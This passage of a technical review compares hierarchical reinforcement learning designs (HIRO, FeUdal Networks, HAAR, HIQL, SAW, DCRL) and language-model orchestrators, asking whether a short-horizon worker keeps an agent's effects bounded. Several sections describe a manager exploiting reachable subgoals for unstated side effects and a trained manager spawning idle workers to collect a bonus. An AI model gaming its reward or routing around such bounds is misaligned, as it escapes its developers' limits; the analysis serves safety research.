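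The worker's reward formula helps explain why λ has to be small. The worker gets its highest possible return, 0, when its subgoal is to stay where it is. Suppose an ant walks 1 unit in ten steps. Ignoring discounting, its return is −4.5 for a subgoal 1 unit ahead and −94.5 for one 10 units ahead. With λ at 0.01, choosing the farther subgoal lowers the manager's reward by 0.9. With λ at 1, it would lower the reward by 90, while the room contains only eight apples worth 1 each. The manager would then get a higher return by keeping subgoals close, whether or not there were apples farther away.

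The same ant can be used to compare the remedies. Assume that it can't walk any faster, that it always heads straight for the subgoal, and that *H* and *k* are both 10. It ends the segment in the same place with either subgoal, so the only difference is what the manager pays:

| System | Penalty for a subgoal 1 unit ahead | Penalty for a subgoal 10 units ahead |
|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 0 | 0 |
| HAC, if it tests the subgoal | 0 | 10 |
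| HRAC | 0 | 9η |
| BrHPO | 0 | 0.9λ₁ |
| S3's variance term | 0 | 0 |
| CHER | 4.5λ | 94.5λ |

S3's variance term doesn't penalise the distant subgoal because the ant misses it by the same amount every time. Srivastava and Jerath mention that one could also penalise the distance by which the worker misses its subgoal, but they used the variance in their experiments.

### Reachable subgoals with an unstated purpose

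None of these remedies addresses sequences of reachable subgoals. In Ant Push, the manager can move the block by sending the ant left, forward and then right. If it divides the route into short enough stages, the worker can reach every subgoal, and the subgoals pass HAC's tests and lie within HRAC's limit. Once the worker is skilled, BrHPO's ratio is close to 0, the outcomes are predictable, and the worker's return is high. The manager still gains from the block's new position, which the subgoals leave out.

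S3's penalty for unpredictable outcomes would not discourage a predictable side effect, such as the ant breaking a vase every time it takes a certain route. In Srivastava and Jerath's Ant Push experiment, after 1 million steps of training, the predicted end states often fell in the area from which the ant would jam the block. After 5 million steps, they stayed clear of it. But the task reward also gave the manager a reason to avoid jamming the block, because doing so ruins the task.

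Zhang and colleagues extended their proof from one segment to a whole episode. Under the same assumptions, and with an optimal worker, a manager restricted to nearby subgoals can earn as much task reward as an unrestricted one. They present this as an advantage because the restriction doesn't rule out the best policy, but it doesn't rule out that policy's side effects either, which matters for the safety of the whole system.

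## How the manager and the task reward shape the worker

HIRO's worker never receives the task reward, but the task still affects which skills it learns, because the manager decides which subgoals the worker attempts and which states it visits. Other designs also include task reward in the worker's own reward, which changes what the worker is trained to maximize as well as the skills it learns.

### Practising what the manager asks for

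HIRO trains the worker's actor to maximise Q(s, g, π(s, g)), averaged over the states and subgoals in the worker's replay buffer. Those states and subgoals depend on the manager. If the manager mostly sends the ant left and forward, the average mostly measures how well the ant walks in those directions, and training does little to improve its walk to the right.

One network with two hidden layers of 300 units handles every subgoal, so improving one movement can make another worse. As an extreme case, suppose the worker could adjust only one number, the force of its steps. The best force is 0.5 on open floor and 0.9 against a block, and training settles on an average weighted by how often each situation occurs. If the ant spends 10% of its practice at the block, the force is 0.54. If a different manager with the same reward formula sends it there half the time, the force is 0.7, and the ant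 also steps harder on open floor.

This influence comes from limited practice and shared network weights. *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Manenti and Iannelli, 2025) analyses a simpler system in which both levels store their values in tables. It assumes that each level keeps trying every choice in every state, so the worker practises every subgoal without limit. Under this assumption, both levels' estimates provably converge to the optimal values if the worker learns much faster than the manager.

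In this system, the manager's policy affects the worker's final values only at a subgoal switch, where the worker's next state includes the new subgoal. If the worker's estimate kept the old subgoal instead, its final values would be the same under any manager. This isn't guaranteed for a neural network trained from a finite replay buffer, so even a worker with a bounded horizon can turn out differently under different managers.

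In a 2018 experiment on HIRO, Nachum and colleagues trained the worker alone for 2 million steps on subgoals sampled from a Gaussian, then froze it and trained only the manager. The frozen worker, which added no exploration noise, was a significant advantage on Ant Gather but hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks.

Nachum and colleagues' explanation is that the navigation tasks need different low-level behaviour at different stages. A worker that keeps learning can adapt when the ant reaches a new part of the environment. The Ant Gather environment is much the same everywhere, so a general ability to walk is enough, and the manager benefits from a stable worker.

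The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed several things at once. The frozen worker practised on different subgoals, stopped learning after 2 million steps instead of continuing for up to 10 million, and probably visited different parts of the environment. In Ant Push, an ant that walks towards random subgoals will seldom reach the left side of the block and then push it to the right. Freezing a worker that had practised on a trained manager's subgoals would have shown how much of the drop in performance came from freezing.

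In the other experiment, relabeling with random subgoals sped up early learning before performance levelled off. This experiment tests the choice of subgoals more directly because it kept the states and actions from the manager's own training and changed only the subgoals.

The levelling off also fits the idea that workers benefit from specialising, but another possible cause is random relabeling, which pairs subgoals with actions the worker would never take to reach them. The critic's estimates for those pairs may be poor.

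### Subgoals outside the worker's practice

A specialised worker might later receive subgoals it has rarely practised, for example from a new manager. The reward formula applies to any subgoal, but it affects the worker's behaviour only through training. Until the worker trains on the new subgoals, its behaviour depends on how well its network generalises.

A goal-conditioned worker may generalise well to goals it has not been trained on. In the four-room maze, Schaul and colleagues' network gave good estimates for goals in a room that had contained no training goals, although that room was much like the other three. HIRO's frozen worker is a less encouraging example, since the manager could give it subgoals, and lead it to places, that it had seldom met in training. The published learning curves show that the system did worse on the navigation tasks, but they do not show how the worker failed.

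Practice also determines behaviour that the reward can leave open, such as whether the worker pushes through an obstacle or goes around it. In Ant Push, the block fills the passage, so the ant can get through only by pushing. If someone moves the trained worker to a room with a vase and gives it the goal of moving 2 units to the right, it might push the vase as it learned to push the block, even if there is space to walk around. A worker trained with the same reward formula among immovable pillars might walk around the vase.

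In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) recorded the goals that a trained manager issued in Seaquest, a submarine game, then gave the worker one of those goals for an entire episode. Each goal produced a recognisable behaviour, such as patrolling one part of the screen or swimming up for air.

The goals were familiar and only their duration was new, so the test doesn't show what happens with a goal unlike any the manager had set. It also doesn't show how much of the behaviour came from the goal. The worker in FeUdal Networks is also rewarded for the game score, and because the submarine stops scoring when it runs out of air, that reward may have contributed to the behaviour.

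### How much task reward the worker receives

CHER sends information about the worker's performance up to the manager. Several other designs send varying amounts of task reward down to the worker. Vezhnevets and colleagues train the worker on the task reward plus a reward for following the manager's goal. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2019) introduces HAAR, which drops the goal-following reward and bases the worker's reward on the manager's estimate of progress at the task. Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) train the low-level policies directly on the task reward in *The Option-Critic Architecture*.

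| Design | Worker's reward | Task reward included | Bounds given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAC (bottom level) | −1 per step until it reaches the subgoal | None | Neither reward nor horizon |
| HIRO | Minus the distance to the subgoal | None | Horizon, if the buffer stores the new subgoal at a switch |
| FeUdal Networks | Task reward plus a reward for following the goal | Part of the reward | Reward and horizon |
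| HAAR | An equal share of the manager's estimated progress | All of it, through the manager's estimates | Reward and horizon |
| Option-critic | Task reward | All of it, directly | Reward and horizon |

None of these designs bounds the worker's effects.

Rewarding the worker only for reaching its subgoal is still common. *From Connectivity to Rewards* (2026) describes the negative distance to the subgoal as the typical reward for training a worker, and *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also bases the worker's reward on distance.

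Some recent work adjusts the distance reward for walls and other barriers without adding task reward. *Incorporating Spatial Information into Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Graph Representations* (2025) introduced G4RL, which records visited states in a graph and links those that the agent has moved between. A network learns from the graph how closely connected two states are, and the worker gets a bonus for being well connected to its subgoal. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, gives the reward as

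r = −‖φ(s′) − g‖² + α D(E(φ(s′)), E(g))

where φ(s′) is a description of the state reached, E is the learned encoding, D scores how well connected the two encodings are, and α sets the size of the bonus. Zhang reports that G4RL significantly improved both HIRO and HRAC on two versions of Ant Maze and on Ant Gather, though training took about twice as long.

This worker still receives no task reward, but the graph contains only states that the agent has visited. The manager's choices therefore affect both the worker's reward formula and what it practices.

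### FeUdal Networks: following goals and scoring points

In FeUdal Networks, a goal is a direction in a learned representation of the state. The goal-following reward compares this direction with the change in the state, using cosine similarity. The result is 1 if the state has moved exactly as requested, 0 if it has moved at right angles, and −1 if it has moved the opposite way. The system averages the result over the last ten goals and the movement since each one. The worker then maximises

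R + αRᴵ

where R is the discounted sum of task rewards, Rᴵ is the discounted sum of goal-following rewards, and α sets the weight on following goals.

Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding would leave R out of the worker's reward. With R included, the worker can gain by disobeying. Suppose the manager tells an ant to walk left, but an apple worth 1 is one step to the right. Counting only the similarity between the current goal and the latest step, the step to the right changes the similarity from 1 to −1, which subtracts 2α from the worker's reward. The worker gains from taking the apple if α is below 0.5. If the apple is two steps away, α has to be below 0.25. Vezhnevets and colleagues sampled α between 0 and 1, so the weight on obedience varied a lot between their agents.

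The worker's horizon isn't bounded either, because R includes task rewards that arrive while the worker is pursuing later goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues gave the worker a shorter horizon than the manager, though. In most of their Atari experiments, the worker's discount factor was 0.95, so task rewards more than ten steps away had about 60% of the total weight. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, they used 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager. A reward 100 steps away was therefore discounted to 37% of its value for the worker and 90% for the manager.

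Vezhnevets and colleagues trained a version whose worker received only the goal-following reward. It did better than the other variants tested but worse than the full system, whose worker also received the task reward. They concluded that the worker benefits from experiencing the task reward.

One of those other variants did the opposite, removing the goal-following reward and training the manager's output with learning signals from the worker. It performed significantly worse than the full system, but the manager's training changed too, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the worker's reward. The best balance also varied by game. Scores rose with α in Gravitar and Amidar, while in some other games the best α was below 1.

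HIRO's poor results with ideas from FeUdal Networks provide little evidence about the mixed reward, because Nachum and colleagues don't list it among the parts of FeUdal Networks that they adapted.

A mixed reward could also reduce side effects. Suppose the task reward includes a penalty of 5 for breaking a vase. In HIRO, only the manager can learn from this penalty. With a mixed reward, the worker also receives it, so the worker can learn to avoid the vase even when the manager's subgoal leads straight through it. The worker's effects on the environment may then be more bounded, although its reward is less so. A mixed reward helps only with damage that the task reward penalises.

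### Recent mixtures

Researchers still use mixed rewards. Lei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air-Ground Delivery in Urban System*, apply one to a delivery service with drones and ground vehicles. The manager decides which fleet should handle each order, and the worker scores the possible pairings of orders and vehicles. The worker's reward is

r = r_ex + α r_in

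where r_ex is the task reward for matching, picking up and delivering orders. The second part, r_in, is positive if the order goes to a vehicle in the manager's chosen fleet and negative otherwise. Lei and colleagues include the task reward so that the worker "cares about the final result". The full system improved the delivery success rate by up to 26% over competing methods, but it also differed from them in its network design and in how it broke up the decision, so the gain isn't a measure of the mixed reward.

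Manenti and Iannelli varied the mixture more directly. In a small grid world, their worker earned reward for reaching tiles that the manager chose. Adding some of the task reward to the worker's reward made learning converge faster. This is cleaner evidence than the delivery result, but it comes from a single simple environment.

FeUdal Networks is still used as a baseline. *HERAKLES* (2025) reimplemented it using a weighted sum of the task and goal-following rewards, with a coefficient of 0.5 on the latter.

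### HAAR: a share of the manager's progress

HAAR's manager picks one of six skills instead of setting a subgoal, and the worker performs that skill for *k* steps. Each skill starts as a pre-trained movement, such as walking in a certain direction, and HAAR keeps training it on the task.

The worker's reward comes from the manager's advantage, which measures how much better a segment went than the manager's value function predicted. At every step of the segment, the worker receives

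r = [ R + γV(s_end) − V(s_start) ] / k

where R is the task reward during the segment and V is the manager's estimate of the future task reward from a state. Suppose V is 300 at the start of a ten-step segment and 350 at the end, and the ant earns nothing on the way. Ignoring discounting, the worker receives 50 ÷ 10 = 5 per step. If the segment had ended somewhere with a value of 280, the worker would have received −2 per step.

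Ending this worker's value estimate at the segment's end wouldn't limit its horizon, because its reward already includes V(s_end), the manager's estimate of all later reward. With Li and colleagues' manager discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50 segments later still counts for about 61% of its value.

Over a whole episode, maximizing the worker's reward is almost the same as maximizing the task reward. Suppose V is 300 at the start, then 350, then 420, and in the third segment the ant reaches the target and earns 1,000. The three advantages are 50, 70 and 580. They add up to 700, which is the task reward of 1,000 minus the initial estimate of 300, because the values in between cancel out. The worker can't change the initial estimate, so it gets the highest total by earning the most task reward.

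Li and colleagues use this cancellation to prove that when the worker gets better at earning its own reward, the whole system also gets better at the task. The proof assumes that the levels take turns learning, that each update improves the level by its own measure, and that the discount factors are close to 1. In practice, Li and colleagues updated both levels from the same experience, which was about twice as fast and didn't reduce performance.

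On Ant Maze, Ant Gather and a maze for a simulated swimmer, HAAR learned faster and reached better results than SNN4HRL, which started with the same skills but froze them. In Ant Maze, one of HAAR's skills developed into turning right and another into walking forward, the movements the route required.

On Ant Gather, adapting the worker helped HAAR, while freezing it helped HIRO. These results don't necessarily conflict. Freezing the worker keeps HIRO's manager from learning from outdated experience, a much smaller problem for HAAR, which trains only on fresh experience.

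HAAR does limit the worker in another way, by restoring some of Dayan and Hinton's information hiding. The worker observes only the ant's body, while the manager also senses the walls and the target. Li and colleagues hid the surroundings from the worker to keep the skills simple and to stop one skill from taking over the whole task. The worker still gets some information about the surroundings indirectly, because the manager chooses skills based on what it senses. If the manager selects a certain skill only at corners, the worker can learn to turn whenever it receives that skill.

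A worker with this reward has an incentive to pursue the whole task but can't locate the target by itself. HIRO's worker observes the target's location but gets no task reward for approaching it.

### Option-critic: task reward alone

Bacon and colleagues' option-critic trains a set of options, along with a rule for when each one stops, to maximise the task reward. It needs no subgoals or extra rewards. When the agent arrives in a new state *s′*, the value of the current option *ω* is

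U(ω, s′) = (1 − β) Q(s′, ω) + β V(s′)

where β is the probability that the option stops there, Q(s′, ω) is the value of continuing with it, and V(s′) is the value of letting the manager choose again. If continuing is worth 8, choosing again is worth 10 and β is 0.25, the result is 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 = 8.5. An option's estimate therefore includes the task reward that later options will earn.

Bacon and colleagues see this as an advantage. They point out that subgoal-based methods train an option for its own reward and ignore how changing it would affect the overall objective. In a four-room grid world, they moved the goal after 1,000 episodes, and option-critic recovered faster than agents without options. Its options also tended to stop near doorways, which are sensible subgoals, although nobody had specified any subgoals.

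The task reward gives the system no reason to keep its levels distinct. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) explains that options trained only for return tend to disappear over time, because basic actions are enough to solve any task optimally. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe two common outcomes, in which either one option takes over the whole task or the manager switches options at every step. In the first case, the "worker" is an ordinary agent pursuing the whole task. One remedy is a deliberation cost, which lets a new option replace the current one only if it is better by a set margin.

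Task reward can also be a poor signal for learning basic movements. At the start of Ant Push, the ant needs to walk left. Moving one unit left increases its distance from the target from 19 to about 19.03 units, which slightly lowers its task reward per step. With a subgoal one unit to the left, the same movement raises HIRO's goal-reaching reward from −1 to 0.

In 2018, Nachum and colleagues tried option-critic on HIRO's tasks. They adapted the official code to continuous actions, then tried a second version whose critic also depended on the worker's action. Neither version performed reasonably, so they left option-critic out of their results table. They thought it failed probably mainly because the low-level policies learned only from the task reward, which made it hard to learn to walk.

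Later work by Nachum and colleagues weakens this explanation. In 2019 they compared HIRO with an options system that also learned from the task reward alone, but in which each low-level policy had its own critic and the manager chose a new option after a fixed number of steps. On four ant tasks, including versions of Ant Maze and Ant Push, HIRO did best overall, but the options system also performed well, while agents without a hierarchy made hardly any progress. An ant can therefore learn to walk from the task reward alone, and option-critic's design, including its learned stopping rule, may have contributed as much to the 2018 failure as the worker's reward did.

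## Whether performance depends on keeping the levels separate

Developers choose designs mainly for their results, so they will keep a worker with a short horizon and no task reward if good results require one, whatever they think about safety. If a simpler system does equally well, they have little reason to maintain two policies, two rewards and a relabeling rule, and may drop the worker.

"Separate levels" can mean separate networks, separate rewards, or decisions made at two different rates. Performance might depend on only one of these, or only on using subgoals at some point during training. A developer could then keep only the part that improves performance and end up without a bounded worker.

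### Four explanations for the hierarchy's advantage

If an agent observes everything relevant, a flat policy, which chooses a basic action at every step without setting subgoals, can be optimal. Yet HIRO solved tasks on which flat agents made hardly any progress. In 2019, Nachum and colleagues tested four hypotheses about why:

| | Helps the agent learn from its experience | Helps the agent explore |
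|---|---|---|
| A subgoal lasts for several steps | The manager makes fewer decisions per episode, so news of a reward reaches early decisions faster | The agent keeps going in one direction and covers more ground |
| A subgoal is a meaningful action | The value of "two units left" is easier to learn than the value of a set of torques | Trying random positions is more informative than trying random torques |

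A random walk illustrates why lasting subgoals might help with exploration. An ant that takes 100 one-unit steps, choosing a new random direction each time, typically ends up about 10 units from where it started. If it keeps each direction for ten steps, it typically ends up about 32 units away.

The experiments used four tasks: Ant Maze, Ant Push, and two in which the ant had to push a small block to a target. Each task had five training runs of 10 million steps.

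In HIRO, one number normally determines both the length of the segments the manager learns from and how often the manager chooses a new subgoal while collecting experience. Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. On Ant Maze and Ant Push, the manager needed to learn from segments longer than one step, but lengthening them further brought no consistent benefit. Keeping each subgoal for longer while collecting experience tended to help on every task except Ant Maze.

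Unlike the flat agents, HIRO often made some progress even when the manager set a new subgoal at every step. Subgoal duration therefore couldn't explain the whole performance gap.

### A flat agent with the hierarchy's experience

Nachum and colleagues next trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, drawing 70% of its training data from its own experience and 30% from HIRO's. If HIRO did well because it explored better, HIRO's experience should be enough for the shadow agent to do well too, but if the reason was that subgoals are easier to learn about than torques, the shadow agent should still fail.

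The shadow agent performed about as well as HIRO on three tasks and slightly worse on Ant Maze. To do this, it needed multi-step rewards, which add up the actual rewards from several steps before using the estimated value of a later state. Three steps worked best. Multi-step rewards weren't enough on their own, since a flat agent with them but without HIRO's experience made almost no progress.

The shadow agent still needed a hierarchy to collect some of its data, so Nachum and colleagues designed two exploration methods that did without one:

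- *Explore & Exploit* trains one flat agent on the task reward and another to reach randomly generated goals. At regular intervals, it picks which agent will act next, choosing the goal-reaching agent 20% of the time. Both agents learn from the same replay buffer.
- *Switching Ensemble* trains five flat agents on the task reward and regularly picks one of them at random to act.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched HIRO on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit did worse than HIRO on pushing the block through a maze, and Switching Ensemble did worse on Ant Push. Leaving the same agent in control for more than one step was almost always better than switching at every step.

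Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the hierarchy's benefit came from exploration. They note that Jong, Hester and Stone identified exploration as a key benefit of options in 2008. The conclusion covers only hierarchies with fixed-length segments, tested on four tasks with a simulated ant. A worker might also be worth keeping if its skills transfer to new tasks, but the experiments didn't test this.

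Explore & Exploit includes a policy similar to HIRO's worker that learns only to reach goals, but this policy only helps collect data. The policy that solves the task learns from the task reward over the whole episode and chooses the torques itself. If exploration were the only reason to have a bounded worker, a developer could use one during training and then deploy an unbounded agent.

In one experiment, HIRO did worse when the manager and worker were combined in one network with separate outputs. Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble also did worse with a shared network. But all five agents in Switching Ensemble have the same reward, so the benefit of separate networks doesn't depend on giving them different jobs.

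### Learning without exploration

An offline reinforcement learning agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour, without acting in the environment during training. If hierarchy helped only with exploration, it should not help offline agents.

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) reports a large benefit from separating the levels. The method first trains one value function, V(s, g), roughly minus the number of steps needed to get from state *s* to goal *g*. It then trains both a manager and a worker to imitate the dataset, using the value function to give more weight to examples that made more progress.

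The manager learns to propose a state *w* that the recorded agent reached *k* steps later. The weight on each example is

exp(β [V(w, g) − V(s, g)])

where *g* is the final goal and β sets how strongly progress counts. The worker learns to take the recorded action, which led to the next state *s′*, with the weight

exp(β [V(s′, w) − V(s, w)])

HIQL's worker shares a value function with the manager, but the final goal doesn't appear in the worker's weight, so the worker is still bounded in both reward and horizon. Its practice subgoals come from the dataset rather than from the manager.

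The two policies have no information that a flat policy couldn't get from the same value function. Park and colleagues argue that they do better because they are less sensitive to errors in that function. Suppose the goal is 100 steps away along a line, and each value estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the true value. The true value is −99 after a step towards the goal and −101 after a step away. The difference is only 2, but the error in the comparison has a standard deviation of about 14, so a flat policy chooses the wrong direction 44% of the time.

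A manager compares subgoals ten steps away in either direction. The error is still about 14, but the difference between the subgoals is now 20, so the manager chooses wrongly only 8% of the time. The worker is ten steps from its subgoal, where the difference is 2 and the error is about 1.4, so it also chooses wrongly 8% of the time. The chance that at least one of them is wrong is at most 16%.

The example assumes that errors at neighbouring states are independent. A neural network's errors are usually similar for similar states and partly cancel when those states are compared, so the flat policy's real disadvantage is probably smaller. In mazes that the agents hadn't trained on, HIQL chose the correct action for distant goals 60% of the time, compared with 47% for a flat policy based on the same kind of value function. But small differences at each step can add up. On one dataset for a large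 ant maze, HIQL succeeded in 88% of attempts and the flat policy in 51%.

### Training a flat policy to imitate the worker

Zhou and Kao (2025), in *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, asked whether a flat policy could get the same benefits as a hierarchy. They first trained a flat policy using progress towards a manager's subgoals, which gives a clearer signal than progress towards the final goal. It succeeded 55% of the time on a large ant maze, compared with 16% for an ordinary flat policy and 90% for HIQL, so the clearer signal accounted for only about half of the gap between those two.

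They attribute much of the rest to the quality of the examples. A recorded action is usually a good way to get where the recorded agent was a few steps later, but it is much less likely to be a good way to reach a distant goal or a subgoal that a manager has generated. HIQL's worker trains on the places the recorded agent soon reached, so most of its examples are good.

Their method, SAW, trains a worker in this way and then trains a flat policy π to imitate it. The flat policy receives only the final goal, and its training maximises

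exp(α A(s, a, g)) log π(a | s, g) − exp(β A(s, w, g)) KL(π(· | s, g) ‖ π_sub(· | s, w))

where π_sub is the worker. The first part rewards the flat policy for imitating recorded actions that make progress towards the final goal. The second part penalises it for acting differently from a worker with the subgoal *w*, and the penalty is larger if *w* is closer to the final goal. With β at 0.3, for example, a subgoal that is ten steps closer to the goal counts about 20 times as much as one that is no closer.

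SAW takes its subgoals from the dataset, so it requires no manager, and after training it no longer requires the worker. The deployed policy learned partly from a bounded worker, but it was also trained directly on progress towards the final goal, and it has no subgoal to limit its reward or horizon.

### Why distant goals make a policy worse at nearby ones

In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained policies on goals at various distances, then used a perfect planner to guide them with nearby subgoals. The tasks and the distance to the subgoals were the same for every policy, so any difference had to come from training.

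Policies trained by plain imitation became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals as their training goals became more distant. Policies trained with reinforcement learning also became worse, but by less.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by how much information a goal provides about the next action. Suppose a dataset shows a robot arranging three cubes, and the robot is equally likely to start with any of them. If the goal is the scene a moment later, it provides log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits of information by showing which cube the robot moved first. But the finished arrangement provides no information about the first move, because all six possible orders lead to the same result.

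They proved that, under standard assumptions, this information never increases as the goal gets further away. A network trained on many distant goals can therefore learn to rely less on its goal input in general. The measurements fit this explanation. Policies trained on more distant goals took actions that were less sensitive to the goal relative to the current state, even when the goal was close.

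Their remedy, S²AW, is an extension of SAW. The flat policy learns to match how the worker's actions respond to small changes in the state, as well as the actions themselves. These are the average success rates, in percent, on some of the simulated robot tasks in a benchmark called OGBench:

| Task | Best of five earlier flat methods | HIQL (two levels) | SAW (flat) | S²AW (flat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
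| Ant, large maze | 83 | 91 | 90 | 93 |
| Ant, giant maze | 16 | 65 | 73 | 87 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 3 | 12 | 35 | 39 |
| Moving two cubes | 40 | 6 | 40 | 57 |
| Moving three cubes | 4 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Button puzzle, 3 by 3 | 95 | 12 | 9 | 15 |

S²AW had a higher average than HIQL on all 16 datasets tested, although some of the differences were small. Part of its improvement on the walking tasks may come from changes to the network design. Subgoals don't always help, since an earlier flat method solved the puzzle almost every time and all three of the newer methods did badly on it.

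These flat policies perform well, but two of them depend on a short-horizon worker during training. The results are therefore much stronger evidence for using a worker in training than for keeping one at deployment.

### Tasks on which two levels still win

Hierarchy may still be necessary even with more data. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained offline agents on up to a billion recorded steps. Standard flat methods often stopped improving well short of full success, and using a network 35 times larger didn't solve the problem.

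Distant goals can cause two difficulties: errors in value estimates build up through repeated bootstrapping, and the best action can depend on the goal in a complicated way. Multi-step rewards reduce the buildup of errors and work in a flat agent, as the 2019 experiments also showed. A hierarchical policy reduces the second difficulty. On a task with eight cubes, the methods with flat policies failed completely, while a hierarchical method had some success.

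A flat method has since overtaken hierarchies on average. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, introduced DCRL, which gives a goal *d* steps away the value γᵈ. If a recorded route from *s* to *g* passes through *w*, the values multiply:

V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

DCRL splits each route in half repeatedly, down to single steps. It learns the values of the short pieces first, then combines these into values for longer pieces. A route of 1,024 steps needs ten levels of combination, whereas one-step bootstrapping needs a chain of about a thousand updates. Because DCRL divides the problem within its value estimates, the policy doesn't need subgoals.

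On five of the hardest OGBench tasks, DCRL succeeded 64% of the time on average. SHARSA, the two-level method that Park, Frans and colleagues had proposed, averaged 55%, and HIQL averaged 21%. DCRL's lead over SHARSA was largest in the giant humanoid maze, where it succeeded 93% of the time to SHARSA's 42%. SHARSA did better than DCRL with four cubes (74% to 37%) and with eight cubes (15% to 5%).

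The cube tasks are shorter than the humanoid maze, so a long horizon can't be the only reason hierarchy helps. Jeon and Lee leave open when hierarchy remains useful.

Some recent systems keep the worker but replace the manager. In *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*, Park, Son and colleagues (2026) calculate subgoals with a formula from a learned representation of the state. Their agent learned to build towers of up to eight cubes without demonstrations or a task reward. It did substantially worse with a fixed number of subgoals, so the researchers suggest that a key benefit of hierarchy may be adjusting the amount of planning to the task's difficulty.

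This planner isn't trained on task reward, so it can't learn to exploit the worker as HIRO's manager can. It could still set a subgoal that the worker can't reach.

Hierarchy can also help outside simulations. In a small test from *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026), a real robot placed 12 of 15 fruits correctly with a separate planner, but only 3 with a single model.

### The pressure to merge

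Choi, Lee and Seo (2026) consider the separation itself a flaw in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*. They object that a worker "blindly executes" bad subgoals because it no longer has access to the final goal, and that training the levels separately stops corrections from passing between them. Their system uses one network to generate a series of subgoals, starting with the most distant, and then an action, with the final goal as an input throughout.

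This system outperformed strong offline baselines, so the 2019 finding in favour of separate networks doesn't hold for every design. Choi and colleagues merged the networks and gave the part that chooses actions more information, but they still weighted each action in training only by progress towards the nearest subgoal, rather than the final goal.

Subgoals also make the worker harder to deploy, which is another reason to remove them. Something must tell the worker which subgoal to pursue, and in a household robot this could mean repeatedly consulting a large vision-language model. Saxena and colleagues present VADAR's lack of subgoals at deployment as a practical advantage. They also found that training the critic on intermediate subgoals improved results on long household tasks, even when the policy learned only from the value of the final subgoal.

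Developers have considerable incentive to remove the worker from the deployed system, but less to remove it from training. SAW and S²AW both use a short-horizon worker as a teacher and then discard it. Two-level systems still perform better on some tasks, especially those with many cubes, but that advantage may not last. Developers who want a bounded worker for safety reasons therefore can't rely on better performance as a lasting reason to keep it.

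These comparisons all measure task success, and none measures boundedness. A flat policy that imitates a bounded worker might behave in the same bounded way, or it might cause more damage because it also learns to make progress towards a distant goal. One could test this by giving SAW's worker and the flat policy the same nearby goal in a room with a fragile object and comparing how often each breaks it. Repeating the test with a distant goal for the flat policy and a series of subgoals for the worker would show whether the difference grows with the length of the task.

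## Managers and workers built from language models

In several systems from 2025 and 2026, one language model plans how to answer a hard question and assigns subtasks, such as "find out who designed this bridge", to other models or to copies of itself. Each worker searches the web or runs code in a separate conversation and sends back a short report. The manager reads the reports, assigns more subtasks if necessary and writes the final answer. Developers usually call the manager an orchestrator, main agent or planner, and the workers sub-agents.

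Language-model systems have a practical reason to keep their workers after training, unlike the robot controllers in the last section. The workers can run in parallel, and their long search records don't fill up the manager's limited context.

Developers don't always disclose how they train such systems. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls Moonshot's Kimi the clearest public example of a trained manager. As of May 2026, the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code described parallel workers but didn't indicate whether their coordination had been trained with reinforcement learning.

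Most of the published systems use a version of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The system attempts the same question several times and compares the rewards. Suppose one of four attempts earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each failure gets −0.58. Training then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempt and less likely to write what it wrote in the failed ones.

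If a worker is trained without a critic, there is no next-state value to compute, so HIRO's ambiguity about which subgoal to use when the manager switches subgoals doesn't arise. A worker has reason to look further ahead if its reward includes the final answer.

### Training the manager over frozen workers

Moonshot's Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, trained a manager that can start many workers at once. The workers are fixed checkpoints from earlier in the model's training, and only the manager learns. Its reward is

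r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

where r_perf scores the final result, r_parallel rewards starting workers, and r_finish rewards the proportion of subtasks that the workers complete. Without r_parallel, the manager tended to do everything itself. But a manager with that bonus can start crowds of workers with nothing useful to do, and r_finish is there to discourage this. Both weights shrink to zero during training, which leaves only the final result.

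The workers receive no reward at this stage. In its account of the swarm, the team doesn't explain how earlier training rewarded the workers for subtasks or how the system decides that a subtask is complete.

On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, the swarm scored 78.4%, compared with 60.6% for the same model working alone. But a single agent that discarded its history when its context overflowed scored 74.9%, so better use of the context could explain much of the difference. On WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts, the swarm scored 79.0% against the single agent's 72.7% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. Neither result tests whether freezing the workers helped, because both compare the swarm with a single agent. According to Kimi's help page *Agent Swarm*, the product still uses this training method and now allows up to 300 workers.

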